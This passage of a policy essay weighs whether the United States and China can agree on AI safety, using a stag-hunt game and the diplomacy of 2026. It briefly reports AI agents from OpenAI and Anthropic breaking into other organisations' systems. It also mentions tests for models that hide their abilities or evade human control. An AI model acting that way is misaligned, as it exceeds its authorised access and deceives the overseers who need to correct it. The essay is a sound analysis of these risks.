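The conclusion is that the United States and China can reach agreements on AI safety. The first premise is well supported. The second is reasonable for some researchers but much less certain for companies and the state. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the party's long-term goals severely constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree that AI must stay under control but mean different things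 by "control".

The third premise is the weakest, because fear of a danger doesn't stop rivals from racing towards it. Two governments may both fear losing control of AI and still expect each other to break a promise to slow down. Their fear could even make them speed up, if each believes it would build the dangerous system more carefully than the other. The premise is more plausible for some kinds of agreement than for others.

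### Joint research and mutual restraint

Joint research needs people on both sides who can do the work. Suppose a laboratory in Beijing and one in London both test whether a model hides its abilities, and then compare results. Each can rerun the other's test without delaying a product or giving up chips. The test works just as well even if the Beijing team took up the subject only because such papers attract citations.

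Publication counts are good evidence that China has many researchers who can do safety work, and the London laboratory can use lists such as Concordia's to find people to contact. Castro (2025), in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, argues that China and the United States don't need shared laws for joint research, incident reporting or adversarial testing of each other's models. The main requirement for this work is therefore skill.

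Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would act on the risks for its own national security, whatever the other did, and they would exchange ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. He considers trust "both unrealistic and unnecessary" for this. He thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a method that made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

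The Center for American Progress goes further and proposes that both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control. It argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build the methods into models that people download worldwide. If that is right, the United States doesn't need to estimate China's commitment to AI safety before deciding to publish.

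Skill isn't always enough for countries to cooperate, even on research. In March 2025 the United States placed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's safety association, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but according to AI Frontiers, its unclear limits are likely to deter researchers. Sheehan points out that some tests for a dangerous ability also help people build that ability. And most of the researchers whose papers are counted work at universities, while companies own the models that most need testing before release.

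Mutual restraint is much harder because a country that slows down can lose time, sales and perhaps military advantage to a rival that continues. Good researchers could help check whether the rival was keeping its word, but they can't make it do so. A country considering restraint therefore needs to know how committed its rival is.

### How sure would a country need to be?

A simple game shows how confident a country must be in the other's restraint before slowing down is worth the risk. Two countries each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one country, and the other's are symmetric.

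| | The other country slows down | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both slow down. But a country that slows down alone gets its worst outcome, so a country that expects its rival to race should race too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan.

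Let *p* be the probability that the other country slows down. The expected payoffs are:

- slowing down: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Slowing down is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means that *p* must be above two thirds.

Suppose, generously, that the Chinese government would slow down if and only if it is committed. Then *p* is the probability that it is committed. Someone who starts at 40% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 to reach the two-thirds threshold. The growth in Chinese safety papers, with the ratio of at most 1.5 suggested earlier, would raise her estimate to at most 50%.

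A ratio of 1.5 would change the decision only for someone who put the probability between about 57% and 67% beforehand. The low safety share, with a ratio of 0.8, would turn someone against slowing down only if they had put it between about 67% and 71%.

The assumption that commitment guarantees restraint is also too generous, because a committed government may race out of fear that its rival will. Suppose a committed government would slow down 80% of the time and an uncommitted one 10% of the time. Raising the estimate of commitment from 40% to 50% then raises *p* only from 38% to 45%. To get *p* above two thirds, she would have to be 81% sure the government was committed. Starting from 40%, that would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6.4.

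The payoffs matter at least as much as these probabilities. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did, so without a way to enforce the deal, no evidence about China's commitment could justify slowing down. Bessent's remarks imply a high value for winning. Someone who expects the winner to lose control of its own system would put the value much lower, and could disagree with Bessent about whether to race even if they agreed on every figure about Chinese research.

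Early warning of cheating would also change the payoffs. A country that could quickly detect that its rival was still racing would lose less by slowing down first. Raising the payoff for slowing alone from 0 to 1.5 lowers the threshold from two thirds to one third. On the simpler assumption, the person who began at 40% would then choose to slow down without seeing any paper counts.

China faces the same decision about the United States. A Chinese official who judged American commitment by papers would find the largest total in the world and a safety share three times China's. These counts might well mislead her into expecting the United States to slow down, even though its president rejects guardrails on AI.

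### The dispute over pacing in autumn 2026

The question of whether to race or cooperate became urgent after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which did not specify how the pacing would work. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace.

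Bessent answered that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. The Center for American Progress pointed out that this objection depends on China's refusal, so Chinese cooperation might change the American position, though it admitted that cooperation might also change nothing.

China's signals were also conditional. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. It asked the United States to distinguish real security threats from commercial competition and to prove that any rules would also bind American companies. Each side was asking for evidence of how the other would act, as one would expect from the game.

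The two governments had held no official talks on AI safety for two years. In late September, during Xi's visit to Washington, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the dialogue, which differ slightly. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place "in November 2026".

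On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. The details of the incident channel had not yet been settled. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that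 use AI. It is unclear whether the new dialogue held a formal session in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Publication counts seem to have played almost no part in any of this. The governments' announcements concern incidents, testing and military decisions, and the Center for American Progress bases its case for talks on self-interest. Thorbecke's column brought a count into the debate, but there is no sign that it influenced either government.

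Most of what the governments agreed can also go ahead without proof of commitment. Each country gains from hearing early about a dangerous incident, and each can try the other's tests itself. The military agreement is a loose form of restraint. Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says the ban on autonomous action covers "major military actions", which leaves room to argue about what is major. Neither country could easily tell from outside whether the other was keeping to the agreement.

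### Who gains from the counts?

The organisations that publish counts have views on relations between the United States and China. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, is the executive director of CSET, which houses ETO. She has argued that the United States can influence China by being honest about what it observes and what it is doing in response, citing the attack on Hugging Face as an example. ETO's figures put China's safety share at a third of America's, so they show no obvious slant towards making China look receptive, which someone with her view might prefer.

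Concordia AI has a more direct interest, because it helped Shanghai AI Lab, whose papers it counts, write a framework for managing frontier risks. A rising total makes Concordia's partners look productive and cooperation look more promising. The count is an obvious reply to the claim by "influential voices" that China doesn't care about AI risk. That claim came up in an interview with two of Concordia's staff on a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast, also called *The State of AI Safety in China*.

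Concordia has also published results that make China look bad, which suggests it isn't only trying to flatter China. Thorbecke's figure on developers' safety results comes from Concordia, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did better than Chinese ones in its comparison of frontier models.

The *Global Index for AI Safety*, which a Chinese scientist introduces, ranks China first in safety papers, while ETO, an American project, ranks the United States first. The two count different topics and use different databases, which could explain the different rankings without national bias.

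People who repeat the counts also have interests. Anthropic sponsored the episode in which Labenz described Chinese safety research. The company wants coordinated pacing, so it gains if Americans believe that China might take part. Labenz paid for his own trip and began by acknowledging that Chinese models have weaker safeguards, which counts against his case. He didn't name the people he had met, so readers can't check those conversations, but the papers he cited are public.

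Concordia's list of papers is public, so anyone who suspects Concordia of favouring its partner, Shanghai AI Lab, could remove the lab's papers and count again. Most of the rise would probably remain, because the lab contributed to only about a tenth of the listed papers.
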